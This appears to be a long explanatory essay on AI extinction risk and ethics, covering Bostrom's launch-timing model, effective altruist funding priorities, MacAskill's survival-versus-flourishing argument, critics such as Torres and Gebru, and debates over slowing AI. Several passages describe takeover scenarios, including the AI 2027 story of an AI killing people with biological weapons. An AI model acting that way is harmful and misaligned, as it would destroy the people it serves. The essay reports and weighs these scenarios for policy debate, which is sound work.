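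Discounting can delay the best launch date or bring it forward. The table applies Bostrom's formulas to a case where the risk is 50% at first and falls by a tenth each year:

| Life after a successful launch | Best wait with no discounting | Best wait with a δ of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| As good as now | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| Twice as good | 9.2 years | 6.7 years |
| Ten times as good | 9.1 years | 4.1 years |

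If a launch would make life longer but no better, the gain is extra years far in the future. An impatient person gives those years little weight and cares more about not dying soon, so they should wait longer. If a launch would also make life much better, waiting delays that improvement, which gives an impatient person more reason to hurry. In this example, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch once life after the launch is about 23% better than life now.

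Bostrom finds that long waits are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves quickly, and waiting gains little if it hardly improves. People who are old, ill or poor should usually prefer an earlier date than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom expects safety research to advance fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so he favours reaching that stage quickly and then pausing briefly before full use, a strategy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that the models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and that they omit much of the wider debate over pausing AI.

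### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was appalled by Bostrom's paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only existing people and mostly ignores what those people want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, but the paper doesn't discuss consent.

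Häggström accuses Bostrom of a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when criticized. Readers will remember the claim that a huge risk of extinction can be worth taking, but Bostrom can always answer that he was only working out what one ethical view implies.

Other readers made similar complaints. Many people want their children to have happy lives and don't want the world to end, and the calculation barely includes such wishes. The paper considers concern for relatives, but only living ones. Grandparents may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake, while the grandchildren may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel out.

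Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse this view all things considered. It might be part of a more plausible view, and he thinks it useful to examine the parts separately. His earlier papers also examined on its own the view that counts all possible future people, which is even further from how governments make decisions. Governments spend far more on present citizens than on protecting distant generations from climate change or nuclear waste.

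That is a reasonable defence of the method, but a less convincing one of the comparison with surgery, because a patient who dies during an operation leaves other people alive, and in most countries surgeons need the patient's consent. The calculation also treats death as the worst possible outcome, though people controlled by a hostile AI, or by whoever controlled a powerful one, might have lives worse than death.

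Bostrom remarks that x could also stand for the share of the population that a launch is expected to kill. One reader noticed that a launch certain to kill 97% of people would then pass the test if the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years instead of 40. Anyone who compares people's claims one by one, as Scanlon does, will reject that trade, and so will most other people.

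Several critics also objected that medicine might greatly extend life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that such progress would be a good reason to wait longer, as the paper says, but noted that it has been slow so far. The likelihood of such progress matters a great deal, because someone who expects to live 200 years anyway loses much less by waiting ten years.

A fairly small amount of concern for future generations also changes the result substantially. Another reader changed the model so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who comes later. In the example with no discounting and a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, this lengthens the wait from about 9 years to nearly 20 and cuts the risk at launch from 19% to 6%.

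## How effective altruists divide money and effort

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to find out, with evidence and careful reasoning, how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. They donate, choose careers for their effects on others, and run organisations that evaluate charities and make grants. Many private donors have to choose between causes such as pandemic defences and malaria nets, which governments seldom have to do. An average project on a more important problem might do more good than an excellent malaria charity, so effective altruists also rank the problems themselves, which they call cause prioritisation. Most of their money goes to global health, animal welfare or reducing catastrophic risks.

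Ethical theory can completely change this ranking. The table uses the cost estimates by Greaves and MacAskill that appeared earlier, including their 0.1% risk from AI, and gives the number of lives that $1 million would save in expectation:

| Whose lives count | Bednets | Pandemic preparation | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 250 | 0.015 | 80 |
| 10^14 future people | 250 | 180 | 1 million |
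| 10^18 future people | 250 | 1.8 million | 10 billion |

A donor who counts only living people should buy bednets, while one who also counts future people, even at the smaller estimate of their number, should fund AI safety. Facts can change the ranking too. If the risk from AI were 1% instead of 0.1%, the figure of 80 would rise to 800.

Animals are harder to fit into such a table. Coefficient Giving, the movement's largest funder, was known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) estimates that the funder's health grants have saved over 100,000 lives and that its work on farming has improved the lives of over 3 billion animals, or about 30,000 animals for every human life saved. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a hen gains from leaving a cage and how much her welfare matters compared with a child's, and neither the total view nor a person-affecting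 view settles those questions.

### What members want and where the money goes

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 EA Survey, which Rethink Priorities summarizes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* Around 70% called risks from AI a top or near-top priority, and about as many said this of global health and poverty. The share was 62% for preventing biological catastrophes, about 55% for animal welfare, 35% for climate change and 19% for mental health.

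Global health was clearly the most popular cause among effective altruists when the surveys began in 2015. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series*, 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

In 2024, highly engaged members still wanted more of the movement's resources to go to longtermist causes (39%) than to helping people in the near term (30%). Less engaged members wanted 30% to go to longtermist causes and 46% to near-term help. Perhaps the arguments for longtermism persuade people who spend more time with them, or people who find them unpersuasive become less involved. A survey that questions each person only once can't distinguish between these explanations.

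Effective altruists' philosophical views predict some of their priorities. People who put the very long-term future first, or who are comfortable with long shots, tend to rate AI higher and global health lower. But Rethink Priorities found that none of the ideas it asked about correlated much with how people rated work on biological and nuclear dangers. That fits the cost-benefit case for pandemic defences, which people can accept without any particular view about future generations.

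The best recent figures on spending come from Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. Lucas Moore works at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. He estimates that the movement's organisations moved about $2 billion in 2025, up from $1.2 billion in 2024. Coefficient Giving moved about $1 billion of it and GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective health charities, about $490 million. The table sets the rough shares beside what the average survey respondent wanted:

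| | Members' preferred split, 2024 | All money, 2025 | Coefficient Giving, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the near term (for the money, global health) | 37% | 50% | 35% |
| Long-term future and catastrophic risks | 35% | 30% | 50% |
| Animals | 24% | 10% | 10% |

The categories don't match exactly, and climate change gets another 5% of the money, but animals clearly get much less than members would give them. The shares also imply that Coefficient Giving supplied about $500 million of the $600 million for catastrophic risks, so it largely decides how much the movement spends on preventing extinction.

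Money for catastrophic risks more than doubled in a year, from about $240 million by Moore's estimates. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its grants for technical AI safety research, from $46 million to $157 million. Some effective altruists had worried that this growth came at the expense of the world's poor. *Historical EA funding data* (2025) at first suggested that AI funding was displacing global health funding, but its author stopped endorsing some of its early observations after adding missing grants. GiveWell's total roughly doubled in 2025.

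Global health may well get a larger share of funding in 2026. In July, GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announced that Coefficient Giving would give GiveWell $1 billion for grants. The earlier commitment was $175 million, and the new one roughly equals Coefficient Giving's spending on all causes in 2025. Coefficient Giving calls the new commitment a one-off surge, made partly because it expects much more philanthropic money for this kind of work in the future. Much of the movement's new money may come from people who got rich from AI, and nobody knows yet which causes they will choose.

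### Splitting a budget between moral outlooks

A funder that maximized expected value on a single theory would pick one cause and fund it until the next dollar did more good elsewhere. In practice, returns diminish as spending grows. As its budget grew, GiveWell lowered the standard a programme has to meet from 8 to 6 times its cost-effectiveness benchmark. It expects this to allow about $90 million in extra grants in 2026. Coefficient Giving tries to equalize the value of the last dollar spent on each cause, which alone would lead it to fund several.

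But diminishing returns can't explain a split between bednets and extinction risk when one theory implies that reducing extinction risk does thousands of times more good. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, gives the total view a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, and assumes that 10^18 future lives are at stake. On the figures above, bednets would save 25,000 people. Pandemic preparation would save 180 million if the total view is right, which is still 180,000 when weighted by that 1 in 1,000 chance. If the foundation simply averages across theories, it will spend its whole budget on pandemic preparation because of a theory it hardly believes.

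The alternative is to divide the money between moral outlooks first and maximize within each share. Coefficient Giving calls this worldview diversification. The foundation might put $50 million into whatever looks best if only living people count and $50 million into whatever looks best on the total view. Judged by either view, it gives up a good deal, but it avoids spending everything on the wrong one.

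Splitting money between worldviews has a reasonable philosophical defence. Averaging across theories assumes that a life saved on one theory is worth the same number of units as a life saved on another, and it is unclear what could make that true. Averaging also means that the theory with the largest numbers determines the result, as Beckstead and Thomas objected. The weakness of splitting is that no theory determines how large each share should be. A foundation that gives half its money to each worldview needs some reason not to give 80% to one of them, and finding both plausible isn't such a reason. Coefficient Giving admits that it still faces some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews.

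Smaller donors can now do something similar. Moore reports that Rethink Priorities has launched a Cross-Cause Fund, the first of its kind, which pools donations and divides them among funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks.

### Whether the movement needs longtermism

In *“Long-termism” vs. “existential risk”*, Scott Alexander (April 2022) complained that effective altruists were increasingly presenting themselves as longtermists, with names like the Long-Term Future Fund. He argued that this made the case for reducing existential risk harder to make. If AI or an engineered virus could plausibly kill everyone within a few decades, it could kill the listener and everyone they love, so they don't need a theory about unborn people to want to stop it. The newsletter Future Matters summarized the worry as being about longtermism as a brand, and not necessarily as a philosophy.

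Alexander also thought that the choice of words determines which objections people raise. Talk of the year 30,000 invites them to ask whether anyone can predict the effects of their actions that far ahead. Talk of existential risk leads them to ask whether there is really a high chance that everyone will die soon, which is the question that most needs an answer. The journalist Matthew Yglesias took a similar line in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

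The surveys give Alexander some support. Between 2022 and 2024, members raised the priority they gave to AI, while their agreement that the very long-term future matters most fell by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. Their average answer to that question was neutral, with members split into two camps. So a good many people who want more work on AI are evidently not longtermists. But people who put the long-term future first still rate AI higher than others do, so longtermism seems to add to their support for it.

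Longtermists can reply that the two ways of thinking lead to the same choice only while the risk is large and cheap to reduce. If the risk from AI is 10%, safety work beats bednets even for a donor who counts only living people. If the risk is 0.01%, saving a living person through safety work costs $125,000 on Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, and that donor should buy bednets. A donor who also counts 10^14 future people would still save lives through safety work for $10 each.

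High costs have the same effect as low risks. Suppose all the cheap measures are in place, and the next one would cost $1 trillion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. That again comes to $125,000 for each living person saved, or $10 a life if the 10^14 future lives are counted. The two donors also differ over disasters that would kill 99% of people. The donor who counts only the living thinks these are nearly as bad as extinction, which was also the view of most people in Parfit's comparison.

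This reply seems correct, but it leaves Alexander's point standing for anyone who accepts the higher estimates of the danger. Ord's figure of 10% for AI makes longtermism unnecessary as a reason to begin. It becomes necessary at the point where the next safety measure saves fewer living people than bednets would, and nobody knows how near that point is. (A reader of Alexander's post offered a more personal defence, that people who already work on these risks need hopeful visions of the future to avoid burning out.)

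### Survival against the quality of the future

Even among people who do put the long-term future first, there is a dispute about whether preventing extinction is the best way to improve it. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, argues that they have concentrated too much on making sure there is a future and too little on making it good. MacAskill (2025), in *Introducing Better Futures*, breaks the expected value of the future into two factors:

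value = Surviving × Flourishing

In the Forethought formula, P is the chance that humanity avoids catastrophe and K is the value of the future if it does. MacAskill uses the same two quantities but measures K as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

In his main example, MacAskill assumes an 80% chance that humanity survives and a future that, if it does, would be 10% as good as it could be. These figures are close to his own view. The expected value is then 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Removing all risk of catastrophe raises it to 1 × 0.1 = 0.10, a gain of 0.02. Making the future as good as possible, while leaving the risk unchanged, raises it to 0.8 × 1 = 0.80, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as large. Raising the quality of the future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would do as much good as eliminating the risk of catastrophe.

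Writing S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the ratio between the two gains is

S × (1 − F) ÷ [F × (1 − S)]

If S is 0.95 and F is 0.05, the ratio is 361, and if they are 0.99 and 0.01, it is 9,801. But if both are 0.8, the two problems are equally large, and if F is 0.9 while S stays at 0.8, survival is the larger problem by a factor of more than two. So the argument depends on the claim that a surviving civilization will probably waste most of its opportunities.

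That claim is surprising, because most people would be delighted with a peaceful and prosperous world that had got rid of its worst faults. MacAskill calls this a "common-sense utopia" and thinks it could still fall far short of the best feasible future. He argues that the best futures are a narrow target that people are unlikely to hit by default. Someone who thinks a common-sense utopia already achieves most of what matters will put F much higher, which removes most of the factor of 36.

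MacAskill also argues that a world that only just avoids destroying itself is probably badly coordinated, so the futures that safety work saves are likely to be worse than average. He adds that work on making a good distant future a great one is more neglected, because few people have any reason to do it, while nearly everyone has selfish reasons to avoid a catastrophe.

He regards tractability, or how much progress a given effort would bring, as the strongest objection. In his example, some amount of work removes a tenth of the risk of catastrophe, cutting it from 20% to 18%. That gains 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 in expected value. To match it, the same work on Flourishing would have to raise F from 10% to 10.25%, which closes 1/360 of the gap between 10% and 100%. If closing a given share of the gap is more than 36 times as hard as removing the same share of the risk, work on survival is the better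 use of effort.

Nobody has good evidence about that number. An asteroid survey has a known cost and a clear result, but we have no comparable way to measure whether a proposal for governing outer space has made the next million years a quarter of a percentage point better. MacAskill suggests preventing small groups from seizing power, giving advanced AI good values as well as making it obedient, and improving early decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. He claims only that such work is in the same range of priority as work on survival, and this caution is justified because it is uncertain how tractable the work is.

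### The Forum's debate week

The Effective Altruism Forum, where members publish and discuss research, held a debate from 17 to 23 March 2025 on whether the next talented person or donor should reduce the chance of extinction or improve the futures in which "we" survive. Readers placed themselves on a scale between the two. The forum's *Existential Choices Debate Week* collects the contributions. *Best of*, a round-up of the week, shows the final vote as an image without a written tally, so the comments are a better guide to why people disagreed.

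Part of the disagreement was about the word "extinction". The organizers defined it as the end of all intelligent life that began on Earth, including digital minds. If an AI killed every human being and built a civilization of its own, that might count as survival. On this definition, most work on AI safety falls under improving the future. Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, records that the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the definition and voted for improving the future, because he thought literal extinction was mostly a danger from future wars. Another voter, William Kiely, ignored the definition because it changed the ordinary meaning of the question. Two people with identical views could therefore have voted on opposite sides.

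Tractability came up repeatedly. Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate, doubted that anyone knew how to improve the distant future except by making sure it happened. He added that visions of the future he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him today, so he was uncomfortable shaping it further. A commenter replied that this doubt defeats itself, because if people can't be trusted to choose a good future, there is less reason to think the one they save will be good. Nick Laing asked for examples of work from twenty years ago that aimed at the distant future and still mattered. That is a fair test, but twenty years is a short time to judge such work, and efforts to prevent extinction would also have trouble passing it.

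On the other side, several people doubted that survival was worth much as things stand. One feared that people would treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals. Derek Shiller argued that everyone already has reason to worry about extinction, but few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future, so a small group working on that could influence decisions that are hard to reverse.

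jackva, a regular contributor, thought the debate was a mistake. *jackva's quick takes* objected that few projects clearly reduce extinction risk or improve the future of a surviving society without doing both, and that weighing extinction against other losses in public makes the movement look out of touch. The point about overlap is a good one, since stronger democratic institutions could reduce the risk of war and also make a surviving society better. But the overlap is incomplete. An asteroid survey does nothing for the rights of digital minds, and a funder with a fixed budget still has to choose between such projects.

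### Who should decide

Very few people make these choices, which concern everyone's future. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who both worked at research centres on existential risk, criticized this in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field's most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", relied on moral views that most people don't share, and that its vague definitions and drastic remedies could be dangerous. They wanted researchers to separate the study of how catastrophes might happen from the ethics of extinction, recruit a wider range of people, and make policy recommendations more democratic.

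The spending figures make this objection harder to dismiss. In 2025, nearly $800 million of Coefficient Giving's money came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and more than $200 million came from other donors. If the couple changed their minds about population ethics, they could noticeably change the world's budget for preventing extinction without anyone else's agreement.

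One reply is that donors to an opera house or a cancer charity don't hold a referendum either, and that most people want humanity to survive. This is convincing for vaccines and asteroid surveys, which impose little on anyone. It is weaker when donors pay for research or lobbying that affects how governments regulate a technology, since other people have to live with the rules. Another reply is that elections leave out future people and animals, so a purely democratic budget would neglect them. That is true, but it doesn't show that a few donors represent them accurately.

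Shulman and Thornley's proposal avoids much of the problem, because governments would spend only what their own citizens' safety justifies. Alexander's argument also helps, because both base the case for prevention more on dangers to living people and less on the moral views that Cremer and Kemp object to.

The democratic objection is stronger against attempts to improve the future than against attempts to save it. Ozzie Gooen, another participant in the debate week, worried that much of the work on improving the future is close to zero-sum: if utilitarians secure 5% more of the universe for their aims, everyone else gets 5% less. MacAskill anticipates a similar worry and rejects committing to any particular vision. He wants society to reach "viatopia", his term for a state in which existential risk is very low, many moral views can flourish, and people make the largest decisions slowly and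 thoughtfully. People with very different values could support that aim, but someone still has to decide which institutions would bring it about, and a handful of funders currently pay most of the people working on it.

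## Arguments over present harms and over slowing AI

Critics outside effective altruism object to its concentration of money, and some also argue that talk of human extinction makes people care less about those who are suffering now. Two of the best known are Émile Torres, a philosopher who spent ten years in and around the movement before turning against it, and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. They and like-minded critics make three claims, any of which could be true even if the others are false: that it is wrong to trade living people for future ones, that the dangers are speculative, and that warnings of extinction divert attention from harms that are already happening.

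### Trading present people for future ones

Torres told the magazine Farsight that longtermism "minimises and trivialises current-day suffering". In Current Affairs' *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), Torres illustrates this by imagining Greaves and MacAskill choosing between two buttons. One saves a million living people. The other raises, by one millionth of a percentage point, the chance that 10^14 unborn people will exist. Greaves and MacAskill had valued such an increase at a million lives, so Torres concludes that they would have to toss a coin, and hopes that nobody else would.

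The arithmetic is right, since 10^-8 × 10^14 = 10^6, so the example is a fair test of the total view combined with expected value, and many people will think that both fail it. (Greaves and MacAskill should slightly prefer the second button if it works by preventing extinction, because it would then also save 80 living people in expectation.) But Torres's conclusion depends on the reduction in risk being tiny. If the second button cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million living people in expectation, and even someone who gave unborn people no weight should press it.

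Torres goes further and says that longtermism has all the ingredients for a "genocidal catastrophe". That conclusion needs another premise, that people may do anything to raise expected value. Greaves and MacAskill's claims are about which causes to fund and careers to choose, and someone can give all their money to pandemic defence without thinking it acceptable to kill anyone. But a longtermist who agrees with them that high stakes override people's freedom to favour their families has to explain why the same stakes would not override the rule against killing.

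Torres also criticizes a passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 dissertation, which suggests that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more. Many readers find this repellent. It is also poorly supported on longtermist grounds, because it assumes that people can tell which present lives will do most for the distant future. If Greaves and Mogensen are right about how little anyone knows of such effects, longtermists have no good reason to favor saving lives in rich countries.

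The moral objection has the most practical force when applied to climate change. Torres agrees that runaway warming is unlikely, and Ord's estimate for climate change was low, so they hardly disagree about probabilities. Torres objects that longtermists treat everything short of the worst case as minor, including the possible displacement of 18 million people in Bangladesh. Bostrom had described even the world wars as "mere ripples" in the larger story of life. On the total view, such disasters are minor only if humanity fully recovers from them, and Alexandrie and Eden showed that even a strict longtermist can't assume it will.

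The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism*, a hostile review of a book by MacAskill, adds that longtermists would regard a peaceful paradise on Earth lasting hundreds of millions of years as a catastrophe comparable to nuclear war, because it would never spread through space. Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation does suggest this. An Earth-bound future of 10^16 lives is almost nothing to someone who expects 10^52 digital lives, but it is most of what someone who uses only the Earth-bound estimate could hope for. The objection is therefore a good one against the largest estimates of the future, but it does not affect the smaller ones.

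### What counts as a catastrophe

In 2024, Torres and Gebru published a paper about what they call TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping ideologies. These include effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to enhance themselves. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces their argument that the drive to build human-level AI has its roots in the eugenics movement. They also accuse AI developers of building systems that harm marginalized groups while using the language of safety to avoid accountability.

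Where an idea came from doesn't affect whether eight billion people are in danger. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all and suggests that the real target may be analytic moral philosophy. The charge about accountability is stronger, because a company can use warnings about future AI, true or not, to distract regulators from its present products.

Torres predicts in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) that superintelligence would probably end the human species even if its makers gave it the goals they want. Torres thinks these goals include replacing humanity with redesigned or digital beings who would colonize the universe. In *AI Safety, Explained* (2026), Torres also objects to the term "existential risk", because on Bostrom's definition a permanent ban on such technologies would be an existential catastrophe.

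That is a fair reading of Bostrom, who doesn't require that *Homo sapiens* itself survive, so he and Torres disagree about what is worth preserving. But people who want to stop AI from killing everyone needn't share Bostrom's hopes for what happens afterwards, and Torres has the same aim as many of the people Torres criticizes.

### Whether the danger is too speculative to discuss

A 2023 editorial in Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. It called warnings about existential risk "fearmongering narratives" and suggested that they helped technology companies attract investment and avoid regulation.

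In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price replies that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In 1986 managers overruled engineers who warned that cold weather could make seals on the Space Shuttle Challenger fail, and seven people died. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price offers this as a crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI that could kill everyone. The median sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's project put the danger at 0.12%, or 12,000 times that limit.

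Price's principle is a good answer to anyone who wants to end the discussion, since Nature's editors had no body of expertise that could have justified near-certainty that the danger was not real. But it settles very little about priority, because it implies that somebody should examine the danger carefully, and a society can do that without spending more on it than on malaria. Price recognizes that the principle would forbid almost anything if taken to extremes, and answers that the probabilities experts give for the danger from AI are far from tiny.

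Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (October 2026) objects to how people frame the debate rather than to the numbers. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on AI, called this "not unreasonable". The magazine complains that journalists believed such insiders too readily, and cites the linguist Emily Bender, who criticizes how news outlets decide who counts as an expert. Questioning the source of a figure like 10% is reasonable, since nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, but distrusting insiders is no way to find the right one. Superforecasters, who mostly don't work for AI companies, gave extinction from AI a 0.38% chance by 2100, much lower than Hubinger's estimate but still far above Price's limit.

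### Testing the claim about distraction

The claim that warnings of extinction divert attention from AI's present harms is easier to test than the others. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested it in three online experiments with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening lines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and another read about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

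Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. The table shows how much the headlines about extinction changed the average rating compared with the control group. "Clear" means the result remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

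| Rating | Experiment | Change | Clear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.28 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.25 | Yes |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | First | +0.18 | Yes |
| | Third | +0.12 | No |
| Immediate harms are likely (1 to 10) | Second | +0.36 | No |
| | Third | +0.07 | No |
| Immediate harms would have a large impact (1 to 10) | Second | −0.42 | Just short |
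| | Third | +0.11 | No |

The −0.42 is the only result here that supports the critics, but it narrowly missed statistical significance, and the effect disappeared in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group still thought AI was much more capable of causing, and much more likely to cause, immediate harms than existential ones. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that they found no consistent evidence of distraction.

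Participants rated the impact of existential and immediate risks about equally. The similar ratings are odd if one of the risks is that everyone dies, though a ten-point scale leaves little room to express how much worse that would be. They also fit Schubert and colleagues' finding that most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad.

The experiments measured what people thought just after reading a few headlines. Critics also worry about how legislators' limited time, researchers' careers and donors' money are used. A parliament could devote its only AI debate to extinction even if people remained worried about bias. In effective altruists' giving, at least, there is little sign so far that one cause is taking money from another, since funding for catastrophic risks and for GiveWell both grew quickly in 2025.

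Longtermists and others reply that concern about one kind of harm often strengthens concern about the other. The essay *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* uses Hoes and Gilardi's results to argue this, and Gilardi himself said in a University of Zurich press release that public debate shouldn't be "either-or". Price adds the practical point that the rules governments make for today's AI will limit what they can do about later systems. A law requiring independent testing, for example, could help catch both a biased hiring tool and a model that can design viruses. The argument is convincing for regulation but less so for charitable budgets, because a dollar spent on AI safety research can't also buy a bednet.

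### Halting or slowing development

The dispute about extinction became a dispute about policy in 2026. According to Prospect, the sudden alarm began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want development of superintelligence to stop. They put the probability of extinction higher than nearly everyone else does, as the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests. If they are right, neither the weight given to future people nor the harm from delay affects the decision. Even Bostrom's 2026 calculation for people now alive, under which risks of up to 97% can be acceptable, would favour never building a machine almost certain to kill everyone.

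The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, finds the book strongest on the claim that a superintelligence could probably kill humanity. The reviewer thinks the book leaves several other premises implicit and wishes it had defended them, but can't say those premises are fatally flawed. This leaves a large gap in the book's argument, because a machine that could kill everyone might still be very unlikely to do so.

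People who want to slow AI down accept that it could bring great benefits and think the danger is large but not certain. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, though he opposes a general pause. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposes a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, put evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block dangerous training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor.

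None of these measures requires anyone to give weight to unborn people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day can be used for a rough check on what such a wait would cost people alive now. Suppose, very generously to those who want to hurry, that the next model would end all death as soon as it arrived. A wait of 90 days would then cost

170,000 × 90 = 15.3 million lives

or 0.19% of the eight billion people alive. The wait would save more people than it cost if it cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.19 percentage points. For Scott Alexander, who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at around 20%, that means removing about a hundredth of the danger. With the superforecasters' 0.38%, it means removing half. With the median sceptic's 0.12%, no wait could remove enough. If the model would prevent only a tenth of deaths, the required cut falls to about 0.02 percentage points,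 which even that sceptic might think achievable.

Also counting 10^14 future people lowers the required cut in risk to about one in six million. So people who give future lives full weight should accept almost any delay that makes AI even slightly safer, whereas those who count only the living need to know how much safer the delay would make it.

### Pinker and Alexander

The psychologist Steven Pinker disagrees with Alexander mainly about probability. In September 2026, Alexander publicly challenged him to a debate about the danger from AI. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth, and gave his arguments in an open letter instead. Alexander replied with his own letter, and Pinker responded in November.

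Pinker argued that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can increase until it becomes omniscience. He thinks any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that his case requires only that this trend continue. He cites research in which one general factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on any one test. He adds that a cruise ship is bigger than a person, even though "big" can mean tall, wide or heavy. He also lists times since 2019 when Pinker doubted that AI would improve much, and points out that an OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids move.

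Alexander clearly wins this part of the argument. According to the Chinese news site IT之家, Pinker admitted that he had underestimated both what language models would be able to do and how recklessly companies would release them. But greater ability doesn't imply that AI will kill everyone. Pinker also argues that people who predict doom confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project likewise expected very capable AI but thought extinction very unlikely. Alexander's reply on intelligence therefore removes one reason for thinking the risk negligible, but it doesn't justify putting the risk at 20%.

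Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, opens with *AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander co-wrote. In one ending, an AI makes the world rich, then finds people an obstacle and kills them with biological weapons in 2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction from AI at between one in five and one in three. He also notes that 2027, the year the scenario's writers had thought most likely, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that their median dates were somewhat later. A vivid story can make a series of uncertain steps feel more probable than it is, and Pinker made this complaint in 2023 too. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes him criticizing chains of reasoning in which "one dubious assumption after another" leads to disaster. He also mocked effective altruists for moving from malaria to filling the galaxy with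 digital minds, so he probably also rejects the claim that the future has astronomical value, but his argument about AI doesn't depend on that.

Alexander and Pinker disagree less about policy than about the probability of catastrophe. Alexander wants better safety research and international agreements to slow AI down. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and calls for careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Both could support much of Amodei's proposed law, though Pinker would have less reason to accept a long delay.

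Jerry Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford, is more dismissive. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, an interview with Yascha Mounk, he compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risk that hostile aliens will land tomorrow. Yet he thinks AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, and he calls biological warfare and possibly nuclear war real existential risks. His view is therefore compatible with giving high priority to existential risks other than AI.

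### The case for speed

Some critics in America want to speed AI up so that China doesn't win the race to develop it, according to The Economist's leading article of October 2026, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*. This is an argument about the downsides of delay, but it could also be one about risk, since a pause by careful developers might leave less careful ones in the lead. In that case slowing down would increase the danger, and the calculation above would have the wrong sign, however much weight one gave to future people.

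The strength of the argument depends on whether rival countries can agree to slow down together and check that the others are doing so. That is why the employees' letter asks for an international effort. According to the notes to Liron Shapira's *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Amodei's September call also made an exception for China and supported controls on chips. The notes link to a report that China rejected the call. An American slowdown without China would be harder to defend, but the United States would lose little from a wait shorter than its lead.

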